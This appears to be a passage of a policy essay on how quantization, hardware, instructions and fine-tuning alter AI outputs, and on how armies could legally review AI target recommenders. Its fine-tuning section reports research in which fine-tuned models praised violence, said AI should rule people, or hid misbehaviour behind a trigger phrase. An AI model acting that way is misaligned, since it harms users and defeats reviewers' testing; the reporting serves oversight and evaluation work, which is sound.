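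*Towards Green AI* (2026) also found that larger models generally tolerate quantization better, and attributes this to spare capacity that absorbs the rounding errors. It concludes that 8 bits are precise enough for practical use, while results at 4 bits depend on the method and the task.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to follow a similar pattern. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. With the best methods, storing the weights in 4 bits usually lowered scores by about one point or less. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost at least 10 points. Scores fell up to four times as much on hard problems as on easy ones, so a test with only easy targets could make a quantized model look safer than it is.

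*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of failures, quantized reasoning models reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. A planning tool could do the same, correctly identifying a building as a clinic halfway through its reasoning and then changing its answer. An analyst who saw only the final recommendation would not know that the tool had earlier identified the building as a clinic.

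The tests on long documents are less reassuring, and they resemble intelligence work more closely. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) gave models of 7 to 72 billion weights tasks such as finding a fact buried in a very long text. The 8-bit versions lost less than one point on average. At 4 bits, the average loss ranged from 1.8 to 6.9 points, depending on the method. NF4 did worst, and WARBENCH also used it for its 4-bit models, so the choice of method may explain part of WARBENCH's result.

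Individual models differed widely from the average. On a multilingual version of the fact-finding task, the 70-billion-weight Llama lost 59 points under NF4, while a Qwen model of almost the same size gained 0.6. Scores could fall up to five times as much in other languages as in English. An army that tested its 4-bit model on English reports and then used it on intercepted messages in another language might badly overestimate the model's reliability.

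A model can also do worse with more bits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. Another model of the same size fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. The quantization method may have suited these models poorly, since other 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-70B have done well. A reviewer who reads "8-bit" in a technical description therefore still needs the test results.

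### Different answers at the same accuracy

Converting a model to run in different software can change individual answers while leaving its accuracy almost the same. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text model with four software packages and compared each version with the original. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision gave the same answers as the original. Four of the 8-bit image classifiers kept almost the same accuracy but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of the labels.

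In one of them, 102 mistakes disappeared and 114 new ones appeared among 7,854 images, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. If a similar program labeled 1,000 buildings for a targeting staff, about 40 labels might change with no visible change in the accuracy score. Even two versions made with the same software disagreed on 3.4% of the images because the engineers had used different sample pictures to set the scales.

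Most of the changed labels were for images where the original model's top two probabilities were close. For one image of a dog, the original model gave golden retriever a probability of 14% and cocker spaniel 12%. After conversion to 8 bits, it gave cocker spaniel 16% and golden retriever 12%. This pattern held only when the conversion worked well. Two classifiers designed for phones lost accuracy in every 8-bit version, by up to 84 points, and their changed labels included many that the original model had assigned with high confidence. An ordinary accuracy test would detect those failures.

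The same effect appears when language models choose between options. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested a model with seven billion weights that picks the better of two answers. Plain rounding of the weights to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, but accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points because 96 wrong decisions became right and 94 right ones became wrong. A planner that ranks courses of action makes similar comparisons, so its top-ranked plan could change even if its overall test score does not.

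Quantization can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the direction is hard to predict. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared small chat models with their quantized copies. At 4 bits, one model became more likely to comply with harmful requests in one type of test, while Llama-3.2-3B, the model that did worst in WARBENCH, became less likely to comply in another. At 8 bits, refusal rates did not change measurably, though individual replies did.

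Kaya's results cast doubt on the general claim that compression weakens safeguards. They do not directly contradict WARBENCH, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from planning a lawful attack. Kaya also made random changes to the weights as large as the rounding errors, and on average these hardly changed the refusal rate. The effect came from the particular pattern of rounding in each version, so an engineer could not predict it from the number of bits.

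### Measured effects of hardware

The clearest evidence on hardware comes from Zhang and Chu's November 2026 study of fairness audits. They kept the model, the records and the cut-offs fixed and varied how the computer did the arithmetic. The tasks were to predict whether people had a high income, were employed, would get a mortgage or would return to hospital within 30 days. A language model with four billion weights made 204,204 of these decisions under each setting.

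| Setting | Chip | Decisions changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic | Three types, from Nvidia and AMD | 0 | 0% |
| Faster mode with slightly rounded inputs | Nvidia H100 | 41 | 0.02% |
| Faster mode with slightly rounded inputs | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 39 | 0.02% |
| 16-bit arithmetic | Nvidia H100 | 586 | 0.29% |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | Nvidia H100 | 3,654 | 1.79% |

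The faster mode changed about as many decisions on the H100, a data-center chip, as on the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, but only about 22 of the affected records were the same on both. All of these changes involved scores close to the cut-off, and none altered the result of a fairness audit under the researchers' planned tests. The 8-bit setting had a larger effect, but it also changed the weights and the running software, so the effect cannot be attributed to the chip.

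Comparing versions of a model at a fixed cut-off can mislead. A larger model, with 24 billion weights, labeled 45% of people as employed with strict 32-bit arithmetic and 54% with 8-bit weights and arithmetic. The 8-bit version also passed a test that the 32-bit version had failed, which allowed a gap of at most five percentage points between the rates for men and women. When Zhang and Chu moved the cut-off so that both versions selected the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too, so it had passed because it labeled more people as employed, not because it was fairer.

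A target recommender that shifted in this way would put about a fifth more buildings on its list, with no new intelligence to justify them. Analysts might notice only that the software had become more productive. Engineers could adjust the cut-off to bring the number down, but some of the buildings on the list would still differ from those listed before the shift.

Hardware effects can be larger when a model writes a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups that combined two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a reasoning model with seven billion weights had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across set-ups in BF16, a 16-bit format. It did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger and easier set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one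 point.

The 9-point figure deserves some caution because the hard set has only 30 problems, so three changed answers move the score by 10 points. Answer length is better evidence that hardware matters, since it varied by thousands of words or word pieces in the reasoning models but much less in the others. A tool that labels images in one step should therefore be less sensitive to the chip it runs on than one that writes several pages of reasoning about where to attack.

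Full 32-bit arithmetic would remove nearly all of this variation, but it takes much more computing time and memory. On the H100, Zhang and Chu's smaller model needed about 7.5 times as much computing time in strict 32-bit arithmetic as in one 16-bit set-up. Storing the weights in 32 bits would also double the memory they need compared with 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues' compromise is to store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, but this still takes far more memory than a 4-bit model. It could suit a headquarters server, but not a laptop that can barely hold the 4-bit version.

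### Instructions and the share of outputs people check

Rewording the instructions can change more of a model's answers than running the model on a different chip. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) asked GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations with different instructions, examples and answer formats. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels. When Yorke ran one configuration five times, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.8% of labels.

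Yorke also tested a rule that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. If a targeting staff applied the same written rule to 1,000 suggestions, analysts might check 410 of them under one set of instructions and nine under another.

Part of this range may be an artifact of the measurement procedure. When the model explained its reasoning before answering, the procedure could pick up the score of a word before the final label. It then recorded near-certainty for almost every output, including many whose labels disagreed with the human coding. The finding is therefore poor evidence of the model's real confidence, but it does show how an automatic check can fail. An engineer who added a request for reasoning, perhaps to make the software easier to understand, could accidentally switch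 off most of the human review.

Asking a model to reason before answering can also help. In WARBENCH, five models had a mode for this, and it raised their compliance scores by 3.8 points on average. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 38.5% to 42.4%, but it lost 24 points when it was quantized from 16 bits to 4, so better instructions would probably not make up for a bad conversion.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

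In fine-tuning, the training software compares the model's answers with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, fine-tuning it for one task can also change how it performs others.

Suppose a simple image program adds 0.5 to a vehicle's military score when it detects tires piled on top, and flags any vehicle that scores at least 0.7. It misses a tank whose crew has covered it with tires. Training on pictures of such tanks raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and the program now flags the tank. It also flags a farm truck carrying old tires to a dump, because the truck's score has also risen to 0.8. Nobody trained the program to do that, and a test that used only pictures of tanks would not reveal it.

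Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised violence, gave harmful advice or said that AI should rule over people when answering questions unrelated to code. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

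The context of the training examples mattered as much as the code. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not develop the wider problem. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase it seemed normal, so a reviewer who did not know the phrase could have tested it at length and found nothing wrong.

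Later work produced the effect more easily. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. They found broad misbehavior even in a model with half a billion weights, and could cause it by training only a tiny set of added weights.

An army would not normally train its model on deliberately harmful advice, so these experiments show how far the effects of training can spread more than how far they are likely to. Ordinary training can have milder side effects. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless instruction data could weaken a model's refusals, although less than training on harmful examples did. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, says that extended training on multi-step tasks made small models prone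 to repeating themselves in loops, which the K2 Team corrected with another short round of training. Even retraining the same model on the same data can change its results. When Zhang and Chu retrained a simple prediction model from a different random starting point, six of its 60 audit results changed, while the faster arithmetic mode changed none.

EdgeRunner 20B, the language model for soldiers' own devices, showed almost no significant losses on general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, according to its developers. This is useful evidence that a model can be trained on military material without losing much of its general ability. But those tests do not measure whether it would identify a hospital beside an ammunition store. An army that relied on them alone could train a model on its doctrine without discovering that the model had become more likely to recommend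 attacks.

### What the measurements leave open for military systems

A new chip is usually the least worrying of these changes. At the same precision, it mostly affects answers where the model's leading options were nearly tied, though long reasoning can magnify the differences. A careful 8-bit conversion of a large model normally reduces accuracy only slightly, but it may change several answers in every hundred. Conversion to 4 bits is riskier, especially for small models, long documents and languages other than English. Fine-tuning and new instructions have no typical effect, because the result depends on what the engineers teach the model or ask it to do.

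None of these studies tested whether a capable model with about 20 billion weights, which an army might run at headquarters and on a laptop, still recognizes the legal limits on an attack after it has been quantized to 4 bits. WARBENCH quantized only models about a fifth of that size or smaller. Zhang and Chu tested a model of similar size, but on civilian records and at 8 bits. Liu and colleagues quantized models with 14 and 32 billion weights to 4 bits, but tested them on mathematics, science and programming.

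These studies also mostly examine one or two changes at a time, while the laptop version differs from the headquarters version in its precision, chip, running software and data. The combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. For example, rounding might make the model slightly worse at noticing that a report is out of date. That might do no harm at headquarters, where the database is current, but on a laptop with a week-old copy it could put a school on the target list.

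Armed forces may have tested such combinations and kept the results secret. No public study compares two versions of a fielded targeting system, such as Maven, on the same cases, or measures whether analysts notice when a version has become worse.

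## Whether every configuration can be reviewed

An army could run such comparisons itself, but the number of versions grows fast. Take an illustrative army that uses three base models to recommend targets. It has fine-tuned four versions of each, perhaps for two regions, for ships and for night-time drone images. Engineers store every version at 16, 8 and 4 bits and run it on five hardware set-ups, from a data center to a laptop. That makes

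3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 configurations.

The count leaves out the instructions, the running software and the connected data, so a second set of instructions would double it to 360. But some combinations cannot exist. If every model has 20 billion weights and two of the five set-ups are laptops with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, only the 4-bit versions fit on those laptops, and the original count falls from 180 to 132.

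### How many tests each configuration needs

A reviewer wants to know how often a configuration makes a serious mistake, such as labeling a clinic as a barracks. No number of tests can prove that it never will, but tests without a failure can put an upper limit on the rate. If a configuration fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the reviewer needs enough tests that a configuration failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

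(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1%, *n* is 299. For 0.1%, it is about 2,995.

| Tests needed, with no failures | Rate below 1% | Rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 299 | 2,995 |
| All 180 configurations | 53,820 | 539,100 |
| All 180, twelve times a year | 645,840 | 6,469,200 |

The last row applies if the army retrains every version each month on new data from the war. This changes all the weights, so last month's results are for models that nobody uses anymore. Smaller updates need fewer tests. Replacing one base model affects 60 configurations and requires 17,940 tests at the 1% limit. Adding a sixth hardware set-up creates 36 new configurations and requires 10,764 tests.

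The formula works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty pictures of the same clinic from one drone flight count as little more than one test. The reviewer must also fix the number of tests in advance, because a reviewer who kept testing until getting 299 passes in a row would eventually approve almost anything. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) applies the same rule to a similar calculation about retrained models. A reviewer willing to accept one failure must say so in the plan from the start, and then needs 473 tests instead of 299 to meet the 1% limit.

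Even a well-run program would wrongly pass some configurations and wrongly reject others. If all 180 configurations failed exactly 1% of the time, about nine would still pass all 299 tests by luck. A configuration that fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests, so the reviewer would have to reject or retest about a quarter of such configurations.

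A 1% limit on serious mistakes may not be strict enough. A recommender that makes 1,000 suggestions a week could still make up to ten serious mistakes a week, and analysts would have to catch them. The limit also applies only to the kind of case tested, so an army that wants separate assurance about clinics, schools and vehicles needs 299 tests of each.

### Running the tests and writing the answers

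Computers can run most of these tests cheaply. Zhang and Chu compared the same models on different chips and published the computing time. Their model with 24 billion weights took 5.14 hours on an H100 data-center chip to make a million short decisions in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 116 hours in strict 32-bit arithmetic. At their quoted rental price of $3.49 an hour, all 539,100 tests would cost about $10 in 16-bit arithmetic and $218 in 32-bit.

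A real program would take more computing time, because a recommender that writes out its reasoning takes much longer than one that picks between two labels. Engineers would also have to test the laptop versions on the laptops. A small 4-bit model in WARBENCH took 17 seconds per recommendation. At that rate, a laptop could finish 2,995 tests in about 14 hours. Software can load each configuration, run the cases overnight and list the failures.

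Writing the cases and their lawful answers is the slow part. Someone has to describe a situation, decide which buildings and people the law protects, and say which recommendations would be acceptable. If this takes half an hour per case, 2,995 cases take about 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one lawyer. The army can use the same cases for all 180 configurations, so the writing time, unlike the computing, does not increase with the number of configurations.

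Many cases have more than one lawful answer, and some have none that lawyers would agree on. Two competent lawyers may disagree, for example, about whether ten expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying an air defense radar. A test can check facts that go into that judgment, such as whether the recommender identified the apartment block, estimated how many people live there and mentioned a smaller bomb, but a person still has to judge proportionality for each attack.

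One configuration's answers are not a safe answer key for the others, because all of them can differ from human coders in the same way. Yorke's study covered about 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers. On 191 of them, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Comparing the configurations with each other would not have revealed those differences. Leaving out the disputed questions raised the main configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label changed. A targeting staff that dropped every case on which its models disagreed could likewise overestimate their accuracy.

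AI judges can help with grading, as they did in WARBENCH, but the judges need testing too. Medicine has the same problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that judges from different model families can share errors. It adds that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set no thresholds for validating language models used as judges. An army could test its AI judges by having lawyers regrade a random sample of their verdicts and every case that involves a protected site.

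A computer also cannot sign the approval, because choosing 1% over 0.1% means deciding how many mistakes the army will accept. Yorke points out that tests alone cannot determine what variation is acceptable for a particular use. Choi and colleagues want a model's documentation to name the people who chose the limit and those who accepted it for actual use. For a recommender, these might be the reviewing lawyer and the commander whose staff will use it.

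### Legal analysis that carries over

Most of the legal reasoning does not depend on the configuration. The 4-bit recommender is a means of warfare if the 16-bit one is, and the same treaties and targeting rules apply to both. If the army collects its surveillance data unlawfully, every version has that problem.

The same is true of dangers that come from the system's purpose. Buchan argues that a review of Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, must warn commanders that attacks may cause excessive civilian harm. The review should also require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack and tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition. This advice would be right whatever numerical precision or chip the system used.

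Test results depend on the configuration, so engineers must repeat the tests whenever it changes. Results from trials of human checking may still apply, depending on what kinds of mistakes the new configuration makes. If analysts caught nine in ten wrong labels from the 16-bit version, they will probably do about as well with another version that makes the same kinds of mistakes, but they may do much worse with one that leaves facts out.

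The army could therefore write one legal opinion for the recommender and attach a separate sheet of test results and conditions for each configuration. It would then reopen the opinion once for a new treaty and need only new sheets for a new chip.

### Full review or a freeze

The army could organize this work in four ways. The table assumes that the army retrains every version each month, unless the arrangement forbids it, and runs 2,995 tests on each configuration.

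| Arrangement | Tests each month | Legal decisions each month | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every configuration | 539,100 | 180 | Problems that hurried reviewers overlook |
| Approve one and forbid changes | None required | None | Changes in the war |
| Approve a tested range | 539,100 | One for the whole batch, plus any version that exceeds the limits | Mistakes that new versions share with the reference |
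| Approve a plan of permitted changes | 539,100 | None, unless a version fails or a change falls outside the plan | Side effects that nobody planned for |

Reviewing every configuration separately is the most thorough arrangement in theory, because it can catch a fault that appears only in one combination, such as an 8-bit version of one model on one chip. However, it needs far more lawyers than any known review office has. If a lawyer spends one working day on each of 180 configurations, twelve monthly rounds take 2,160 days, which is full-time work for about ten people. Britain's review team had three in 2016. Lawyers who had to sign 180 nearly identical forms every month would probably also stop reading them closely, so their signatures would add little to the automatic tests.

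Approving one configuration and forbidding changes takes far less work. The army needs 2,995 tests and one legal decision, and nobody has to argue about whether a change is material. A freeze also blocks harmful changes that the tests would have missed, provided someone enforces it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an official registry that would record the state of each reviewed system and check it again later. If a system learned something in the field without authorization, the authorities could revoke its approval.

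A frozen recommender could not adapt as the war changed. It would go on mislabeling tanks covered in tires, and it could not learn that civilians now drive at night in convoys. The army would also have to use the same configuration in every unit. A 16-bit version would not run on the laptops, and a 4-bit version would give headquarters a weaker model than its servers can run. Repairs could also be a problem, because a security fix or a replacement chip would change the frozen configuration. Freezing works better for a narrow tool with a stable job, such as software that recognizes one class of warship, than for a general target recommender.

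### A tested range around a reference

With a tested range, lawyers review one reference configuration in full, and the approval also covers others that perform almost as well on the same cases. Zhang and Chu propose a similar procedure for fairness audits. The auditor lists every configuration that the user may run. Each configuration scores the same records in two separate runs, and the auditor counts the decisions that differ from the reference. If some configurations pass and others fail, the user must either shorten the list or have each configuration audited.

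Reusing the same cases saves the lawyers a lot of reading. One 8-bit configuration in Zhang and Chu's study changed 1.79% of a model's decisions. At that rate, a new version of the recommender would answer about 54 of the 2,995 cases differently, and the lawyers could read only those. Suppose they find that 50 of the new answers are lawful alternatives, such as striking another part of the same depot, and that four are unlawful. If the reference passed every case, the new version has failed four, and the reviewer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. That would meet a 1% limit but not a 0.1% limit.

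The approved range has to be a list of combinations that engineers have tested, because a model that works at two settings may not work at one between them. In the Finnish study of hospital records, a model did much worse at 8 bits than at either 16 or 4. Temperature limits are more predictable, since a radio that works at −20 and at 40 degrees will normally work at 20 as well. Under Zhang and Chu's procedure, a change to the chip, its driver or the precision reopens the audit, and the old result stands only if the new set-up reproduces the same decisions and verdicts.

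Who writes the list also matters. Zhang and Chu warn that an organization under audit could pick a configuration that happens to pass, so they give the choice to the auditor. In a ministry, the reviewing lawyer and an independent test team would then decide which configurations to compare, rather than the project office. They would have to ask units what they actually run, since a laptop left off the list would be used in war untested.

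A tested range catches most versions that have become worse than the reference, but it misses mistakes that both versions share and no test case covers. If neither version recognizes a field hospital in tents and the test cases include only hospitals in buildings, the comparison will not reveal the problem.

### The FDA's plans for permitted changes

The last arrangement lets lawyers approve changes in advance. The FDA can approve changes to medical AI this way, where a maker would otherwise have to apply again for each significant modification. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; reissued August 2025) describes the process. The guidance is not binding, but such plans have a basis in US law.

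The maker submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make, how often, and whether a person or the software will carry them out.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and which results count as a pass.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

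Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The agency recommends that the plan list a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. They can include new hardware, an updated operating system or different cloud servers, but the device must stay within its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

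Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize some of the FDA's examples of what manufacturers could and could not change under a plan. The maker of a patient monitor could retrain its model to reduce false alarms, but could not add a new kind of prediction. The maker of software that examines skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but could not start selling it directly to patients.

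A plan for the target recommender could follow the same pattern. It might let engineers retrain the model each month on new pictures of vehicle types it already covers, or move it to any of three named chips. It would not let them add buildings to a vehicle recommender, replace the base model or connect the software to a weapon. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for civilian systems. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the outset do not create a new system under the Act. But a change of purpose requires a new assessment. One example in *Update Opacity* (2026) is a move from "decision support" to "automated decision".

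Retraining is the hardest change to approve in advance, because the lawyers can examine only the training method, not the model it will produce. Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained the same models to detect made-up answers, changing only the random starting point and the selection of examples. One set-up scored 0.884 on average against a required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below 0.70. Another never failed in 59 runs on the original task, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs when applied to dialogues. An army that moved a reliable training procedure from one theatre to another could see similar failures.

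The plan should therefore require engineers to test every retrained model before release, however well the method has worked so far, and to count the failures. By the same formula as before, 59 training runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 5% of the time. If a new version fails, the army keeps using the old one. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the FDA's protocol also covers monitoring after release and criteria for going back to an earlier version.

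The FDA also wants makers to keep test data separate from development data. This would matter even more to an army that ran the same 2,995 cases every month. Engineers who saw which cases the model failed would be tempted to train it on those cases, which would raise its scores without improving its judgment. The test team should keep the cases secret and replace some regularly. Writing 250 new cases a month would take about 125 hours of a lawyer's time and renew the whole set in a year.

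Another of the agency's rules guards against small changes adding up. If a maker seeks clearance for a later product by comparing it with a device that has a change plan, it must use the version of that device from before the planned changes. The army's original reference configuration would serve the same purpose.

A change plan would catch planned updates that fail their tests and any update that falls outside the plan. It could miss a side effect that nobody thought to test for, such as the model becoming worse at noticing ambulances after retraining on vehicles. It also takes more work at the start than a single review, because lawyers have to think through changes that may never happen.

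The comparison with medicine is imperfect in two ways. First, the FDA is a separate body that can go to court, and a maker that departs from its plan risks having its product seized. Nobody outside the defense ministry would enforce a plan for a target recommender, though the ministry could partly make up for this by having the approval lapse automatically when engineers depart from the plan. Second, an enemy will study the recommender and disguise itself to fool it, a problem that diagnostic programs don't face with diseases. The plan would need new deception tests as the enemy's methods changed, and the lawyers could not write those tests years in advance.

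A tested range with a short plan looks like the best of these arrangements for most recommenders. The range would cover the configurations that units already use, and the plan would cover a few routine changes to them. Both depend on one reference that lawyers and engineers have examined thoroughly. The army could also cut the work by using fewer configurations. Two base models, two fine-tuned versions of each, two precisions and three hardware set-ups make 24 configurations, which need 7,176 tests at the 1% limit instead of 53,820.

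### An approval with conditions

A reviewer can approve a system for some conditions and not others, as with Buchan's armed vehicle and its checklist for commanders. A commander can see everything on that list, such as the rain or the state of the road.

A commander cannot see how many bits a model uses, so the approval of a decision aid has to identify the configuration precisely enough for the computer to check it. Engineers can calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the file that contains the weights, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. Zhang and Chu checked such fingerprints before each run of their simpler models. The recommender could do the same every time it starts, and suggest targets only if the fingerprint matched the one in the approval.

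Precision needs more care because a model's label describes how the computer stores numbers, not necessarily how it calculates with them. Zhang and Chu note that the widely used program TensorFlow switches to faster, coarser arithmetic by default on recent Nvidia chips. Another program, vLLM, automatically runs a model stored in 32 bits at 16 bits. To check the precision a chip was actually using, they had it perform a small calculation with a known answer and measured the error. They did not record every software library in their runs, and they admit that their records are incomplete by the standard they propose.

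An approval of the recommender might set the following conditions for the headquarters server and the field laptop. All the details are invented.

| Condition | Headquarters server | Field laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Recommender 4.2, with the fingerprint in the annex | 4-bit copy of Recommender 4.2, with its own fingerprint |
| Precision | 16-bit weights, 16-bit calculation | 4-bit weights, 16-bit calculation |
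| Hardware | One H100 chip with the tested driver | The tested laptop, with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory |
| Software and instructions | Versions listed in the annex | Versions listed in the annex |
| Connected data | Live intelligence databases | A copy no more than 24 hours old |
| Approved use | Suggesting vehicles and buildings | Suggesting vehicles in daylight |
| Human check | An analyst opens the source reports and checks the current list of protected sites | The same, and headquarters confirms any target within 500 meters of a protected site |
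| Use stops if | A recheck finds that analysts accepted a clinic or school as a target | The start-up check fails or the data copy expires |
| Approval ends | After six months | After three months |

The two columns share one legal opinion, and the differences come from the tests. In this example, the 4-bit version did well on vehicles in daylight and badly on buildings, so the reviewer approved it only for vehicles in daylight. An officer at the front who needs to know about a building has to ask headquarters.

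Commanders would probably object most to the limit on the age of the data. A unit that lost its connection for two days would also lose its target suggestions, at the time when it was hardest to get help from anyone else. The reviewer could let the unit keep using the laptop to summarize reports, or accept older data for moving vehicles in an area without civilians. But extending the limit for every kind of target would risk another case like Minab, where the map was out of date.

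The conditions also have to cover the equipment used with the recommender. Buchan points out that a state may combine a purchased weapon with other means or methods that the seller never considered. If headquarters began sending the recommender's vehicle suggestions directly to a drone unit, every line in the table would still be true, but the analyst might no longer check the suggestions first. The approval should therefore specify who receives the output as well as what produces it.

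### Models that a vendor hosts

The start-up check works only on a computer that the army controls. A vendor that runs the model in its own data center can change the weights, the precision and the chips without renaming the product. Zhang and Chu conclude that an auditor cannot currently verify the settings of a hosted model. They would record such a configuration as unverified.

Yorke's study used GPT-4o under its general name instead of specifying a dated version, and repeated the test about five months after the first round. It therefore cannot separate the effects of the different instructions from those of any changes to the model between rounds. An army that specified its model the same way and investigated a mistaken strike five months later might be unable to find out which version had suggested the target.

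A reviewer without inside access could at least watch for changes by asking the same questions every day. By the formula above, 149 fixed cases give a 95% chance of revealing a change that affects 2% of answers. But if answers varied as often as they did between Yorke's repeated runs, about four of the 149 would differ with no known change. The reviewer would first have to measure this normal variation and then use many more cases to detect a real change beyond it.

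To review a hosted model properly, the reviewer would need access that ordinary customers do not get:

- a dated version of the model that the vendor promises to keep running unchanged until an agreed date;
- a record, attached to every answer, of the weights, precision, software and type of chip that produced it;
- notice before any change, and a period in which both versions run so that engineers can compare them on the same cases;
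- a way to run the secret test cases without the vendor storing them or using them for training;
- the results of all fine-tuning runs that the vendor made for the army, including those it threw away.

The last item matters because the customer normally sees only the finished model. Choi and colleagues point out that the company that trains it sees every run, including the discarded ones. They looked at 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and none of the descriptions reported how often training had failed. A vendor that needed five attempts to produce a good recommender may need five again next month, and the reviewer should know that before approving a plan for monthly retraining.

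Vendors have reasons to resist some of this, because keeping an old version running for one customer ties up expensive chips, and a vendor may spread its customers' requests over several types of hardware. The army can solve both problems by paying for its own servers in the vendor's data center. The reviewer would still rely on what the vendor reports, which is a weak basis for approving a weapon when states are not permitted to rely on the maker's word that it is legal. Likewise, an agency can enforce NSPM-11's rule against unapproved vendor changes only if it can tell that the model has changed.

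The surest solution is to run a copy of the model on computers that the government controls. The army's engineers can then check the fingerprint, fix the precision and keep old versions for investigators. The vendor has to trust the government with the model's weights, which may be the vendor's most valuable property, and the government has to buy and staff the servers. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would record whether a model's state is fixed, versioned or attested. A reviewer could use those categories to limit how a model is used. A hosted model whose state nobody can confirm might still be acceptable for drafting summaries that analysts check against the originals. It should not rank targets, because the army could not show that the model it reviewed is the one giving the answers.
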